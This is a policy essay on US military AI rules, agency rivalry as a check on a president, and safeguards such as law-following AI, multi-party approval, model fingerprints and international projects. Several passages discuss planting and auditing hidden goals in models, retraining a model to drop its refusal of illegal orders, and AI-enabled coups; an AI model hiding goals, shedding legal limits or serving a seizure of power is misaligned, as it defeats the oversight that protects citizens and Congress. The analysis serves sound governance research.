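Current policy leaves legal judgments to people. The main document, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has called "appropriate" a flexible term. A commander can meet this standard by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without approving each shot. The directive doesn't ban weapons that choose and attack targets without further human help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

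Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. They and the weapon's testers ask whether it works as commanders intend, which is a different question from whether it would help a commander break the law. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, though a recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't cover the AI that counterattacks in Rozenshtein's scenario.

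Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but that the military fields them as semi-autonomous, which means a human operator selects the targets. A change in policy could remove that operator without any new technology.

On June 5, 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could shorten testing and limit human judgment. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. The law requires it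 to tell the defense committees about any change within 30 days.

In the memorandum, Trump says AI must respect the chain of command, which he defines as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". He also bans using AI to conduct unlawful surveillance or censor free speech. That language supports robots that refuse illegal orders, but he doesn't say what a system should do when it receives one. He makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

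The memorandum is clearer about who may stop a system. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the policy as working more closely with AI companies as long as they comply with the Pentagon's demands. Hegseth had already ordered vendors in January to accept "any lawful use" of their models, the policy that led to the break with Anthropic.

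The rule keeps a company from overriding elected leaders in the middle of a battle, and it removes a switch that a hacker might find. But it also means that no outside custodian can do what the Atomic Energy Commission once did. The memorandum doesn't create such a custodian, so the government will have to create one separately if it wants one.

Congress may write some of the rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on June 10. The bill would require autonomous systems to let people supervise them, stop them and take manual control, and to record how they chose their targets. It would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. Most of this language came from Democrats. Republicans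 on the committee accepted it but also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The bill's requirement for target records could be its most useful provision against an abusive president, because investigators could later see what a system did and on what grounds. The weak point is enforcement, which relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office. The administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee's text was also only a draft and was less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals.

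The existing rules haven't always worked either. In October the Government Accountability Office reported on Pentagon projects that included AI for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage. Officials said such projects don't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### How the military uses frontier models

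Military use of frontier models is already broad, though much of it is office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its roughly three million personnel access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. More than a million of them used it in the first few months. In the June memorandum, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff without delay and to buy them from several vendors. This policy is nearly the opposite of how the government treated the atomic bomb, and it makes it less likely that only a few officials will have access to the models.

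Staff also use AI to write software, under procedures that took effect on September 8 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). In October the department started a pilot program in which AI helps manage classified information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). A system that helps decide what is secret also affects what Congress and the public can learn.

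The Pentagon's Maven system, built by Palantir, uses AI to combine satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help officers find targets. On September 16, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves them less time to intervene. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that the witnesses were concerned about more than weapons that fire by themselves. An officer with no time to check a target also has little chance to refuse an unlawful strike.

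Unlike the robot army in Forethought's scenario, the American military still needs people to fly most of its aircraft, crew its ships and occupy territory, and those people can refuse orders. But the Pentagon is trying to get robots into service faster and to put fewer people in charge of them. In July Hegseth created the post of manager for unmanned systems, which reports directly to the department's leadership, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). On September 30 he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

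Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan to put the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star officer. The Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the command partly working by October 1. One headquarters could buy cheap drones faster than several competing services could. But if it controlled the drones in operation as well as buying and preparing them, it would also weaken counterbalancing, the practice of dividing armed force among separate commands.

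A new combatant command needs Congress's approval. The Senate committee has recommended a similar command, so the two branches may agree. But the officials in charge of the plan wrote that if Congress doesn't pass the legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

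## Rivalry between agencies as a check on the president

The armed services compete for budgets and missions, as do civilian departments. This competition can restrain a president even when their officials care little about the separation of powers, because each service or department has something to lose if another office takes over its work.

### How departments resist an order

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison described what became known as the bureaucratic politics model. In this model, policy comes from bargaining among officials who see the same problem differently because they have different jobs, and the result may be one none of them would have chosen. Departments also influence the president's options. In October 1962 the Air Force told John F. Kennedy that it couldn't be certain of destroying every Soviet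 missile in Cuba, and it planned a far larger attack than some of his advisers wanted. This helped push him toward a naval blockade.

Richard Neustadt, a former aide to Harry Truman, argued in *Presidential Power* (1960) that a president's power is mainly the power to persuade. Officials have their own legal duties, budgets and allies in Congress, so they need reasons to cooperate. Neustadt found that they carried out an order promptly and without argument only under unusual conditions: the order was clearly the president's own, its meaning was clear, he gave it publicly, and the people who received it controlled everything they needed to carry it out and accepted his right to give it.

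In July 1970 Richard Nixon approved a plan for the intelligence agencies to use burglary, mail opening and wiretaps against domestic radicals. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover objected, and Nixon withdrew his approval within days. Hoover seems to have acted out of fear of exposure and resentment of other agencies' intrusion on his work rather than concern for civil liberties, since the FBI was itself secretly disrupting political groups at the time. His objection stopped the plan because Nixon needed the FBI's agents and Hoover was very hard to fire.

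A department's legal powers can have the same effect. In March 2004, Justice Department lawyers decided that part of George W. Bush's warrantless surveillance program was illegal and refused to certify it. Bush renewed the program without their certification, then agreed to change it when the deputy attorney general and the FBI director prepared to resign. But most of the surveillance continued, and the public did not learn of the dispute until later.

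### Rivalry that serves the president

Presidents can also benefit from rivalry. Franklin Roosevelt often gave overlapping jobs to officials who disliked each other. Harold Ickes and Harry Hopkins, for example, ran competing public works programs. Each brought his complaints to Roosevelt, who learned more than either man would otherwise have told him and made the final decision himself.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner criticized Allison on similar grounds in 1972. A president picks most of the senior officials and decides whom to listen to, so quarrels among them may matter only on issues he hasn't taken an interest in. Krasner also worried that Allison's model let presidents blame the bureaucracy for decisions they had made themselves.

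Either account can be right, depending on whether the president can get what he needs elsewhere. If two departments can do the same job, he can give it to the more willing one. Hoover could stop Nixon because no other agency had thousands of agents across the country. To replace the FBI, Nixon had to rely on amateurs. In 1971 he set up a small team of investigators in the White House, known as the Plumbers, and two of its members went on to plan the bungled Watergate burglary.

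### Evidence from coups

Rulers who fear a coup often set up rival armed forces outside the army's command, such as presidential guards or militarized police, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined data on many countries' security forces with sixteen case studies. She found that counterbalancing made coup attempts less likely to succeed but no less frequent, and that creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt the following year.

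Her later book uses data on 110 countries over fifty years, drawn from more than 2,200 documents and other sources, as she explained in *6+1 Questions* (2021). She included rulers who fell as well as those who survived, because many earlier studies had looked mainly at successes and so couldn't show whether counterbalancing caused them.

One reason a second force may help is that soldiers in separate organizations have trouble coordinating, which Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, expected to make plotting harder. De Bruin found that this mattered less than the second force's own interests. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* explains that members of a presidential guard expect plotters to demote or disband them, so they have a reason to fight. Twelve of the sixteen coup attempts De Bruin examined closely had failed.

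Fighting back can lead to much more violence. De Bruin found that few coup attempts lead to civil war, but that the risk is higher if the ruler has an armed counterweight. She contrasts two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that became a civil war. In his dissertation, Powell found that authoritarian leaders were more likely to face an insurgency when they had both heavily divided forces and a high risk of a coup.

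De Bruin's finding about new forces may not be causal. A ruler who expects a coup is more likely both to create a new force and to face a coup attempt, and according to The Strategy Bridge, she admits her data can't rule this out. The type of force also seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services preceded more attempts, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect.

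These results apply only loosely to the United States. De Bruin said in an interview that her book covers traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against coups, not "self-coups", in which a sitting leader seizes more power. The counterweights in her data usually protect the ruler, so an American president with a loyal guard force would be safer from generals but more dangerous to everyone else. Her work does support the narrower idea that an organization will resist if it expects to lose from giving in. Hoover was in roughly that position in 1970.

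### The 2026 dispute over AI

Trump's officials disagreed about AI for most of 2026. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described who had influence in June, and Curi described the factions in October. The table combines their accounts with later reporting.

| Official | Position | Main source of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent, Treasury secretary | Faster action on cyber risks and some oversight of labs | Trust of companies and infrastructure operators |
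| Susie Wiles, chief of staff until November | Some oversight, and better relations with Anthropic | Coordinating the agencies from the White House |
| Howard Lutnick, Commerce secretary | Voluntary model reviews, with export controls in reserve | Legal power over exports |
| Emil Michael, Pentagon technology chief | No company limits on lawful military use, and little new regulation | Military contracts and blacklisting |
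| David Sacks, outside adviser | No new regulator | Earlier role in designing Trump's AI policy |
| Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence | Expected to reconcile the others | Chairing the Super Intelligence Force |

The National Security Agency (NSA) came closest to defying another part of the government. In April, it was using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, even though the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. One source in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) said other parts of the Pentagon were using the model too. Axios also reported that month that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, didn't have access.

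Administration officials also disagreed about who should respond to Mythos. Bessent thought the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. The White House postponed an executive order on AI yet again on May 21, and Trump signed it on June 2.

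He assigned the order's cyber tests to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and gave no role to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center had recently announced new testing agreements, then removed the announcement when told to, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). But the order left Commerce's legal powers intact. Within two weeks Lutnick had imposed export controls on Anthropic, which had to pull back its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

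Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5, though the agency may still have been able to use earlier versions, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The Pentagon's label hadn't stopped the NSA from using Anthropic's technology, but another department's export controls interrupted that use almost at once.

The factions were still contradicting each other in September. Lutnick said on September 2 that the administration trusted Anthropic and that the company was "back on the right side". The next day Michael reaffirmed the Pentagon's label, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. Commerce was also competing for influence with the White House science office, which had fewer legal powers. Curi's *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*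 (2026) reported that officials were debating whether to create an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the industry-run body that supervises stockbrokers, and that Sacks opposed any new regulator. A White House spokesperson called the reported tension "fake news".

### Whether the dispute limited Trump

The NSA may have ignored the Pentagon's position when it used Mythos, but it probably wasn't defying the president. By April a court had suspended Trump's ban on Anthropic's products, and his staff were negotiating with the company over access to the model.

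There is better evidence that officials changed Trump's mind. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that they were meeting almost daily in September to discuss possible guardrails. Trump still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). By the end of the month he had accepted no binding rule, but he had signed the voluntary accord with the AI companies, which included outside audits he had shown little interest in. Bessent and Wiles may have helped persuade him, though the hacking incidents that summer may have persuaded him just as much.

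Trump also kept the final decision when his advisers disagreed in public. In mid-November the White House ordered Commerce to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely. Hours later Trump said he understood "both sides" and would decide himself, according to *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026). Bessent had publicly criticized Commerce as too soft on chip exports. Their quarrel left Trump free to choose either side's position or reject both.

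The faction that favored oversight also depended heavily on Wiles. On November 6 Trump announced that his deputy chief of staff, Stephen Miller, would replace her as chief of staff on November 9, and that she would move to the president's political operation (Whisnant 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). He didn't cite AI policy as a reason. Wiles had coordinated the agencies' work on AI for eight months, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the gap that the staff changes left. Congress had no say because the Senate doesn't confirm chiefs of staff.

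So far, the dispute seems mostly to have determined whose advice Trump followed and how soon. That fits Krasner's view better than Allison's, although the dispute isn't a demanding test of either. None of the reports describes Trump giving an order about AI that a department thought plainly illegal, so they don't show whether the Treasury or the NSA would have refused one.

The rivalry helped outsiders learn what was going on, since much of the reporting relies on officials who spoke anonymously. Congress also learned from the agencies, though not always accurately. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. An unnamed official later said that Warner had misunderstood and that the NSA had been running an authorized security test. A rival agency with its own access to the model could have helped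 Warner check what he had heard.

### One model for every agency

Fusion could weaken this check in several ways. First, if every department used the national project's model, whoever ran the project could cut off a department that objected. The NSA could turn to earlier versions of Mythos because it had separate arrangements for them. An agency without such arrangements might lose its analysts' main tool the same week it challenged the White House.

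A shared model would also expose disagreement to the White House early. Suppose the president wants AI to search bank records for people who fund protests against him, and a Treasury lawyer thinks this is illegal. Today she could research the law, show her memo to a colleague at the Justice Department and warn the Treasury secretary before the White House heard anything. If she used the project's model for the research, a White House coordinator with access to its logs could read her questions that morning and have her reassigned by the afternoon.

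In *AI 2027*, shared logs restrain the Oversight Committee because every member can read them. The danger is one-way access, where the White House can read the Treasury's requests but not vice versa. The government could build such access for a good reason, since a coordinator such as Clayton might need to see a lot of traffic to detect spies.

Agencies that use the same model may also make the same mistakes. Before the Iraq war, the CIA judged that aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium. Experts at the Energy Department, who knew more about centrifuges, correctly thought the tubes were for rockets, and State Department analysts agreed. If all three agencies had relied on one model that favored the CIA's explanation, they might well have reached the same wrong answer. Rivalry produced the correct answer in 2002, but it did not stop the war, because George W.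 Bush accepted the CIA's view.

Replacing officials with AI would probably do the most damage to this check. Neustadt thought officials rarely carried out a president's orders without further persuasion, but an AI system could routinely meet most of his conditions for their doing so. It could verify that an order came from the president, ask what he meant and open whatever files it needed. It would accept his authority if it had standing instructions to do so. Only publicity would be missing, and that mattered largely because it put pressure on reluctant people. A president would also no longer need amateurs to get around the FBI. A few aides with a superhuman model might investigate his opponents better than the FBI could.

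According to De Bruin, presidential guards resist partly because their members want to keep their jobs. An AI system would also lack this motive, since it has no pension or career to protect. It might not resist if the White House took over the Treasury's work, unless its developers had trained it to defend the department's legal duties.

### Reasons to keep separate models

Agencies would have strong reasons not to rely on a single model. The NSA and the CIA guard their sources closely, and neither would want the other's staff to see what it asked an AI. Their work also differs, and a model trained to find flaws in software may be poor at recognizing forged passports. Using one model for every agency would also reverse Trump's June policy of buying from several vendors.

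Past attempts to centralize have left a lot of rivalry in place. After the September 11 attacks, Congress created the director of national intelligence to make the intelligence agencies work together, but the Pentagon kept much of its control over the NSA and its other intelligence agencies. Departments also get their powers and money from separate laws. Congress had given Commerce power over AI exports, so Lutnick could still control them after Trump left his department out of the June order.

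Departments that shared a model could still want different things. The Treasury and the Pentagon could get opposing arguments from the same model by giving it different instructions and data. An older model could still help the Treasury's lawyers review a legal memo, even if it couldn't match the project's best work on cyber operations.

But these reasons protect rivalry only if the president lets departments act on them. He can fire a secretary who insists on a separate model, unless Congress requires and funds one. The departments would also need their own data, computers and people to act on a model's output. If the Treasury had its own model but the White House had automated the rest of the department, the model could flag an illegal order, but no staff would be left to refuse it.

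### The cost of keeping rivals

Preserving rivalry can leave agencies without information or tools they need. Before September 11, the CIA knew that two of the future hijackers were al-Qaeda operatives with links to the United States, but it didn't tell the FBI in time to stop them. A similar problem arose in April 2026, when the NSA had the Mythos model but CISA, which needed to warn power companies and hospitals about new attacks, did not. Sharing one system could fix gaps like these.

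Running several models also means paying for extra computers, security staff and tests, and disputes over which agency should be in charge take time. In June, agencies wanted Mythos but had no guidance from the White House, according to *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). Delay is useful when a president wants something illegal, but it can be dangerous when a foreign government has found a flaw in the electrical grid.

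Rivalry also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for failures. If hackers shut down a bank using a model that the government had reviewed, the Treasury could point to Commerce's review, Commerce could point to the NSA's tests, and the president could say that his advisers had disagreed. Scott Kupor, a member of the Super Intelligence Force, has suggested that the government may divide AI regulation among several agencies. That would preserve some independent power within the executive branch, but Congress would have to specify what each agency is responsible for.

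## Designs meant to keep the checks working

Congress could divide responsibility for AI among several agencies by law, but the division would restrain a president only if he couldn't undo it himself. It therefore helps to ask of every proposed safeguard whether the person it restrains could remove it alone. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025), a short book on AI and democratic government, argues that the design should hold up even if voters one day elect a would-be tyrant.

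The Constitution makes it hard to design a safeguard that survives a president's opposition. After *Slaughter*, a president can probably fire most senior officials who exercise executive power, so a safeguard inside the executive branch may last only until the president objects to it. Congress could put the safeguard in an office of its own, but in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. An office that works for Congress can therefore inspect a national AI project but can't give it orders. The more durable designs rely on judges, private companies and foreign governments, because they can refuse a president without losing their positions.

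Forethought thinks a safeguard can help even if a leader could remove it. Some leaders who would never plan a coup might still take an easy opportunity, which the safeguard removes. If the safeguard barely slows the engineers down, a leader also has no good excuse for dropping it.

### Outsiders who can inspect the project

Rozenshtein wants the Congressional Research Service to hire more AI experts. The president couldn't fire them, but they would need security clearances from executive agencies, and his classification rules would govern what they could see. Congress could make the project's funding depend on whether they get access.

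The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* proposes an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or a similar body outside the executive branch. Executive agencies have good reason to check whether a model secretly favors its developer or a foreign power, but little reason to check whether it favors the president. These agencies also license chip exports, bring antitrust cases and buy the models, so a lab may try to please them without being asked.

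The evaluator would need deep access. In one experiment the foundation describes, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data, and a team that could only query the model failed. In a merged project, the executive branch would hold the weights and training data. A president could order the project to withhold them from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), but GAO would know immediately and could tell Congress.

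An inspector general for AI, which Rozenshtein also suggests, would have better access but less protection. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes modeling the office on the special inspector general for Afghanistan's reconstruction, with technical experts on its staff. The office fails the removal test because the president could fire the inspector general, although Congress should at least be notified.

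Outside evaluators could also work inside the project. METR, a nonprofit, has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Evaluators based on site could test models, question engineers, and see how people use the models after testing. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study from the consultancy Gladstone AI, reports that dozens of government officials and lab researchers complained about how little the two groups could talk. Some labs' policy teams choose what officials hear. The study recommends that overseers talk to the researchers directly and constantly.

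In a merged project, the director could cancel the evaluators' contract or classify their findings. Congress could make this harder to hide by requiring the evaluators to state publicly each month whether they still had full access. A missing statement would warn Congress without revealing any secrets.

### Models for Congress and several suppliers for the military

Inspectors with much weaker AI than the project's might not understand what they found. Fisher argues that Congress and the courts should use AI to expand their oversight while people stay in charge. Forethought proposes basing how widely AI is shared on what it can do. Under this proposal, representatives of every party would have AI that is good at political strategy, and people who protect critical systems would get the best cyber tools first. AI that designs weapons would stay inside the government, and several bodies would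 watch how officials use it.

Congress could have a model as good as the project's and still lack the computers to check all of the project's work. Suppose the project runs a million copies and Congress has enough computers to run a thousand. If checking a task takes a tenth as much computing as doing it, Congress could check about 1 percent of what the project does, which might be enough for a well-chosen sample.

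A president couldn't easily take back a model that ran on Congress's own computers, though he could withhold the next version. If the model ran on the executive branch's computers instead, he could cut off Congress's access in minutes. But giving Congress its own copy would create another place for spies to steal the weights.

Forethought recommends building military AI systems with help from several independent AI projects, so that a secret loyalty in one company's model doesn't spread to every weapon. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump already directed national security agencies to buy from several vendors, but a procurement statute would last longer because a president can revoke his own policy with a signature.

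Having several suppliers protects the country better against a corrupt supplier than against a president. If three companies all agree to build robots that follow the president's interpretation of the law, he can use all three companies' robots. Forethought hopes that contract terms will restrain officials, because a government can't change a contract without the company's agreement. Anthropic kept its restrictions in its dispute with the Pentagon, but the Pentagon turned to OpenAI.

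### Approval by more than one person

Harris and Harris start from the nuclear chain of command and ask how many people should have to approve a major decision, but they don't propose a number. They point out that nuclear operators have few choices, whereas someone using an AI system can type almost anything. A second person would therefore have to judge an open-ended request, not just confirm a code.

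They add that nobody should use a highly persuasive model alone, because it might talk that person into something. This rule would help against a lone insider or a manipulative model, but less against a president who had chosen both people using the model.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give binding authority to a civilian board of technical experts. The project would need the board's approval before it trained a much larger model or used one for research, and the riskiest decisions would require a supermajority. She wrote nine months before *Slaughter*, after which a president could probably fire the board's members. She leaves the concentration of power outside her study and limits the board to technical safety, where it could stop a model that was escaping human control. It therefore could not stop a president from using a well-behaved model against his opponents.

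Another design limits how much force one person commands. Forethought says that no individual should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Suppose the army has 20,000 armed robots, split among 40 officers who may each command no more than 500. If a tenth of the force could be enough for a coup, as Davidson suggests, a plotter would need only 2,000 robots, or four commanders. The cap would have to be lower, or the other units would need standing orders to intervene.

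The president outranks all 40 commanders, so the cap would restrain him only if they could refuse him and he couldn't quickly replace them. Forethought also mentions letting judges, whom the president can't fire, veto some uses of military AI. Judges already approve search warrants at short notice and could approve the use of robots inside the United States in the same way. They would be much less suited to reviewing operations abroad, where courts usually refuse to judge military decisions and a cyberattack may last only minutes.

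### AI that follows the law

The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* define law-following AI as AI agents that refuse illegal orders and also refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful orders.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents used in government should be required to follow the law. They worry about "AI henchmen", systems that are loyal to their boss and take the law into account only when breaking it might get the boss into trouble. They would bar AI agents from sensitive government jobs unless the agents have been shown to follow the law reliably.

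One of their examples shows that automation can remove legal liability as well as the chance that someone will refuse. A prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the missed doses permanently damage the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay. But that law covers only a "person", so he couldn't sue an AI warden that did the same thing. The medical staff would not be liable because the AI had deceived them. If the state were also immune, he would have nobody to sue.

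Banning AI agents from such jobs would be simpler, but O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that a ban would last, because the agents could improve public services, foreign rivals would use them, and the government may need AI to supervise other AI. Perhaps the most significant objection to their own plan, they concede, is that requiring proof of lawfulness might slow the government's adoption of AI.

#### Who says what the law is

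A law-following system needs a way to decide what the law requires when officials disagree. It could use its own judgment, but then millions of copies might act on an eccentric reading of a statute. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which ties its decisions to a human authority. O'Keefe and colleagues find this more appealing, though disputes over many legal limits on the executive branch never reach a court. A system that predicts rulings would also have to ignore some ways of escaping liability, such as hiding evidence or getting a pardon.

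Alternatively, the system could accept the president's interpretation of the law, as executive branch employees must. The president could then remove the safeguard with a memo. A statute could require the system to follow the courts' interpretation instead, but O'Keefe and his coauthors leave open whether that would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for his own branch.

Relying on judges to settle disputes would create another concentration of power, because one judge's ruling might change the behavior of every government system at once. One proposal is to send these disputes to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. Congress would still have to say what the system should do until the panel ruled. It could require the system to refuse any disputed use of force against Americans in the meantime.

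An AI system that obeyed the law perfectly could still carry out some dangerous orders. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* argues that it wouldn't be clearly illegal to station autonomous drones in every country, ready to attack that country's leader if the drones decided that certain conditions were met. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) says that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful at an AI system's speed and scale. For example, an officer learns little from reading a few public posts, but a system that reads everyone's posts could identify the president's opponents. Congress would need to prohibit such orders by law before a law-abiding system would refuse them.

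In principle, law-following AI is compatible with the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" of a model. The system would do anything legal and refuse the rest, so the dispute would then be about who decides what is legal.

#### Who can retrain it

Anyone with a law-following model's weights and enough computing power can train it to stop refusing illegal orders. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest chips that run only AI agents certified as law-following by a public or private body. Congress could require the government to run its agents only on those chips. Forethought suggests storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that later checks could show whether the model had changed.

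A president might still run a retrained copy on ordinary chips, but Congress would be more likely to notice if he equipped a whole army's data centers with them.

### A president orders a rule removed

Suppose Congress has created a national AI project whose model controls the army's robots. The law requires the robots to refuse to detain members of Congress unless a judge has issued a warrant. Five of the board's seven members must approve any change to the model, and the chips run a new version only after three of five keyholders sign it. GAO automatically receives a fingerprint of whatever version is running. The president, who can fire the director, the board and the keyholders, says that several members of Congress are foreign agents and orders the project to remove the rule.

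| Step | Who would have to agree | Who outside the executive branch would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Start the change | The director or a replacement | Nobody, unless the director talks |
| Approve it | Five of seven board members | The Senate, if the president needs new members |
| Retrain the model | About a dozen engineers | Nobody, unless one of them reports it |
| Sign the new version | Three of five keyholders | Nobody, unless one of them reports it |
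| Load it onto the robots | The technicians who run them | GAO, when the fingerprint changes |

If five members vote no and the president fires them, the Senate would have to confirm at least three replacements before the board could approve the change. The Senate would have weeks of warning and could refuse to confirm them. Even if it did confirm them, the board would break the law by approving the change, because the rule is in the statute and only Congress can repeal it.

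The president's faster option is to ignore the board. His attorney general writes that the voting rule is unconstitutional, and the White House deals directly with the project. He then needs the cooperation of fewer than twenty people: the director, a dozen engineers, three keyholders and a few technicians. He can replace any who refuse. If AI did the engineering, he might need fewer than ten. The new version could be running within days.

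GAO would detect the change at once, and if the president cut its connection, the lost connection would also be a warning. But GAO couldn't stop the robots. Congress could hold hearings, begin impeachment or ask a court for an emergency order, but it might have only hours to act. The statute would therefore make the rule hard to remove in secret, but not impossible to remove.

If the rule had been only a presidential policy, with no board, keyholders or fingerprint, the president would have needed the cooperation of only the director and the engineers, and Congress might not have learned of the change until the robots arrived.

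### Alternatives to a single American project

One alternative is to keep several private labs and regulate them. If the robots ran on models from three companies, the president would have to ask a company to remove the rule. Its executives could refuse, sue or tell the press, and he couldn't fire them. But if each company supplied a third of the robots, he might need only one willing company. This design would work much better if the other companies' systems could switch off robots that broke the rule. It also requires regulators who can enforce safety rules without deciding what the models are used for. Otherwise, the government would gradually gain the control the design is meant to prevent.

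William MacAskill, a philosopher, would share control with other countries. His proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is still a work in progress. It is modeled on Intelsat, the international satellite organization. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. They would hire one or more companies to build the AI, and they would stop training frontier models outside the project.

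In one design, the United States would share control with other founding countries but hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, including the model's basic goals and its deployment, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If there were nine founders, the United States would need at least five others to agree. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch that could shut down the data centers, half of which would be on American soil.

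An American president couldn't fire the Japanese prime minister, so these vetoes pass the removal test better than any purely American board. MacAskill also expects the members to insist on checks because each would fear domination by the others. But the president could send troops into the American data centers, and if the model was already running there, the troops might be able to copy its decrypted weights before anyone used the switch. MacAskill accepts that the project would probably be more bureaucratic and that more participants could make secrets harder to keep. The plan also depends on the United States agreeing to share control, which he thinks it might do to split the cost and secure its chip supply.

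Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes relying on investors instead of allied governments. One or more private companies would develop AGI. People, funds and governments around the world could buy voting shares in them. The American government could still block unsafe products and demand better security, but it would promise not to nationalize the companies. The companies would use legal devices to make seizure expensive and put some data centers abroad, where other governments could take them over if the American government broke its promise.

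The design protects the company because seizing it would harm powerful people, including Americans. A president who took it over would anger investors, pension funds and allied governments. But a promise not to nationalize is only as strong as the law behind it, and the Defense Production Act would still exist. Bostrom concedes that AGI companies might be easier political targets than defense contractors, because they could earn enormous profits while employing few people. He also thinks rapid progress might require officials inside the company or a formal partnership with the government, which could still lead to a merger.

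He argues that his model is fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people from ownership and influence. This is a good point about fairness between countries, but it has little bearing on whether Congress could restrain a president. Wealthier people can also buy more shareholder votes, and the richest 1 percent own almost half the world's wealth. A single dominant company could also become the private monopoly that supporters of a state project fear.

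### What Congress and the labs have adopted

By December 2026, Congress and the labs had made more progress on controlling weapons and companies than on restraining a president. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would regulate autonomous weapons. The House bill on the Defense Production Act would put a condition on orders to companies, but a president could meet it alone by declaring an emergency. The Foundation for American Innovation has proposed an evaluator for Congress, but the proposal has not become a bill.

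Some labs have adopted parts of law-following AI. O'Keefe and colleagues noted in 2025 that leading companies were already instructing their agents to follow the law, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes provisions against concentrated power. But a lab can rewrite its own instructions, and the audits in the September accord don't cover the government's use of AI.

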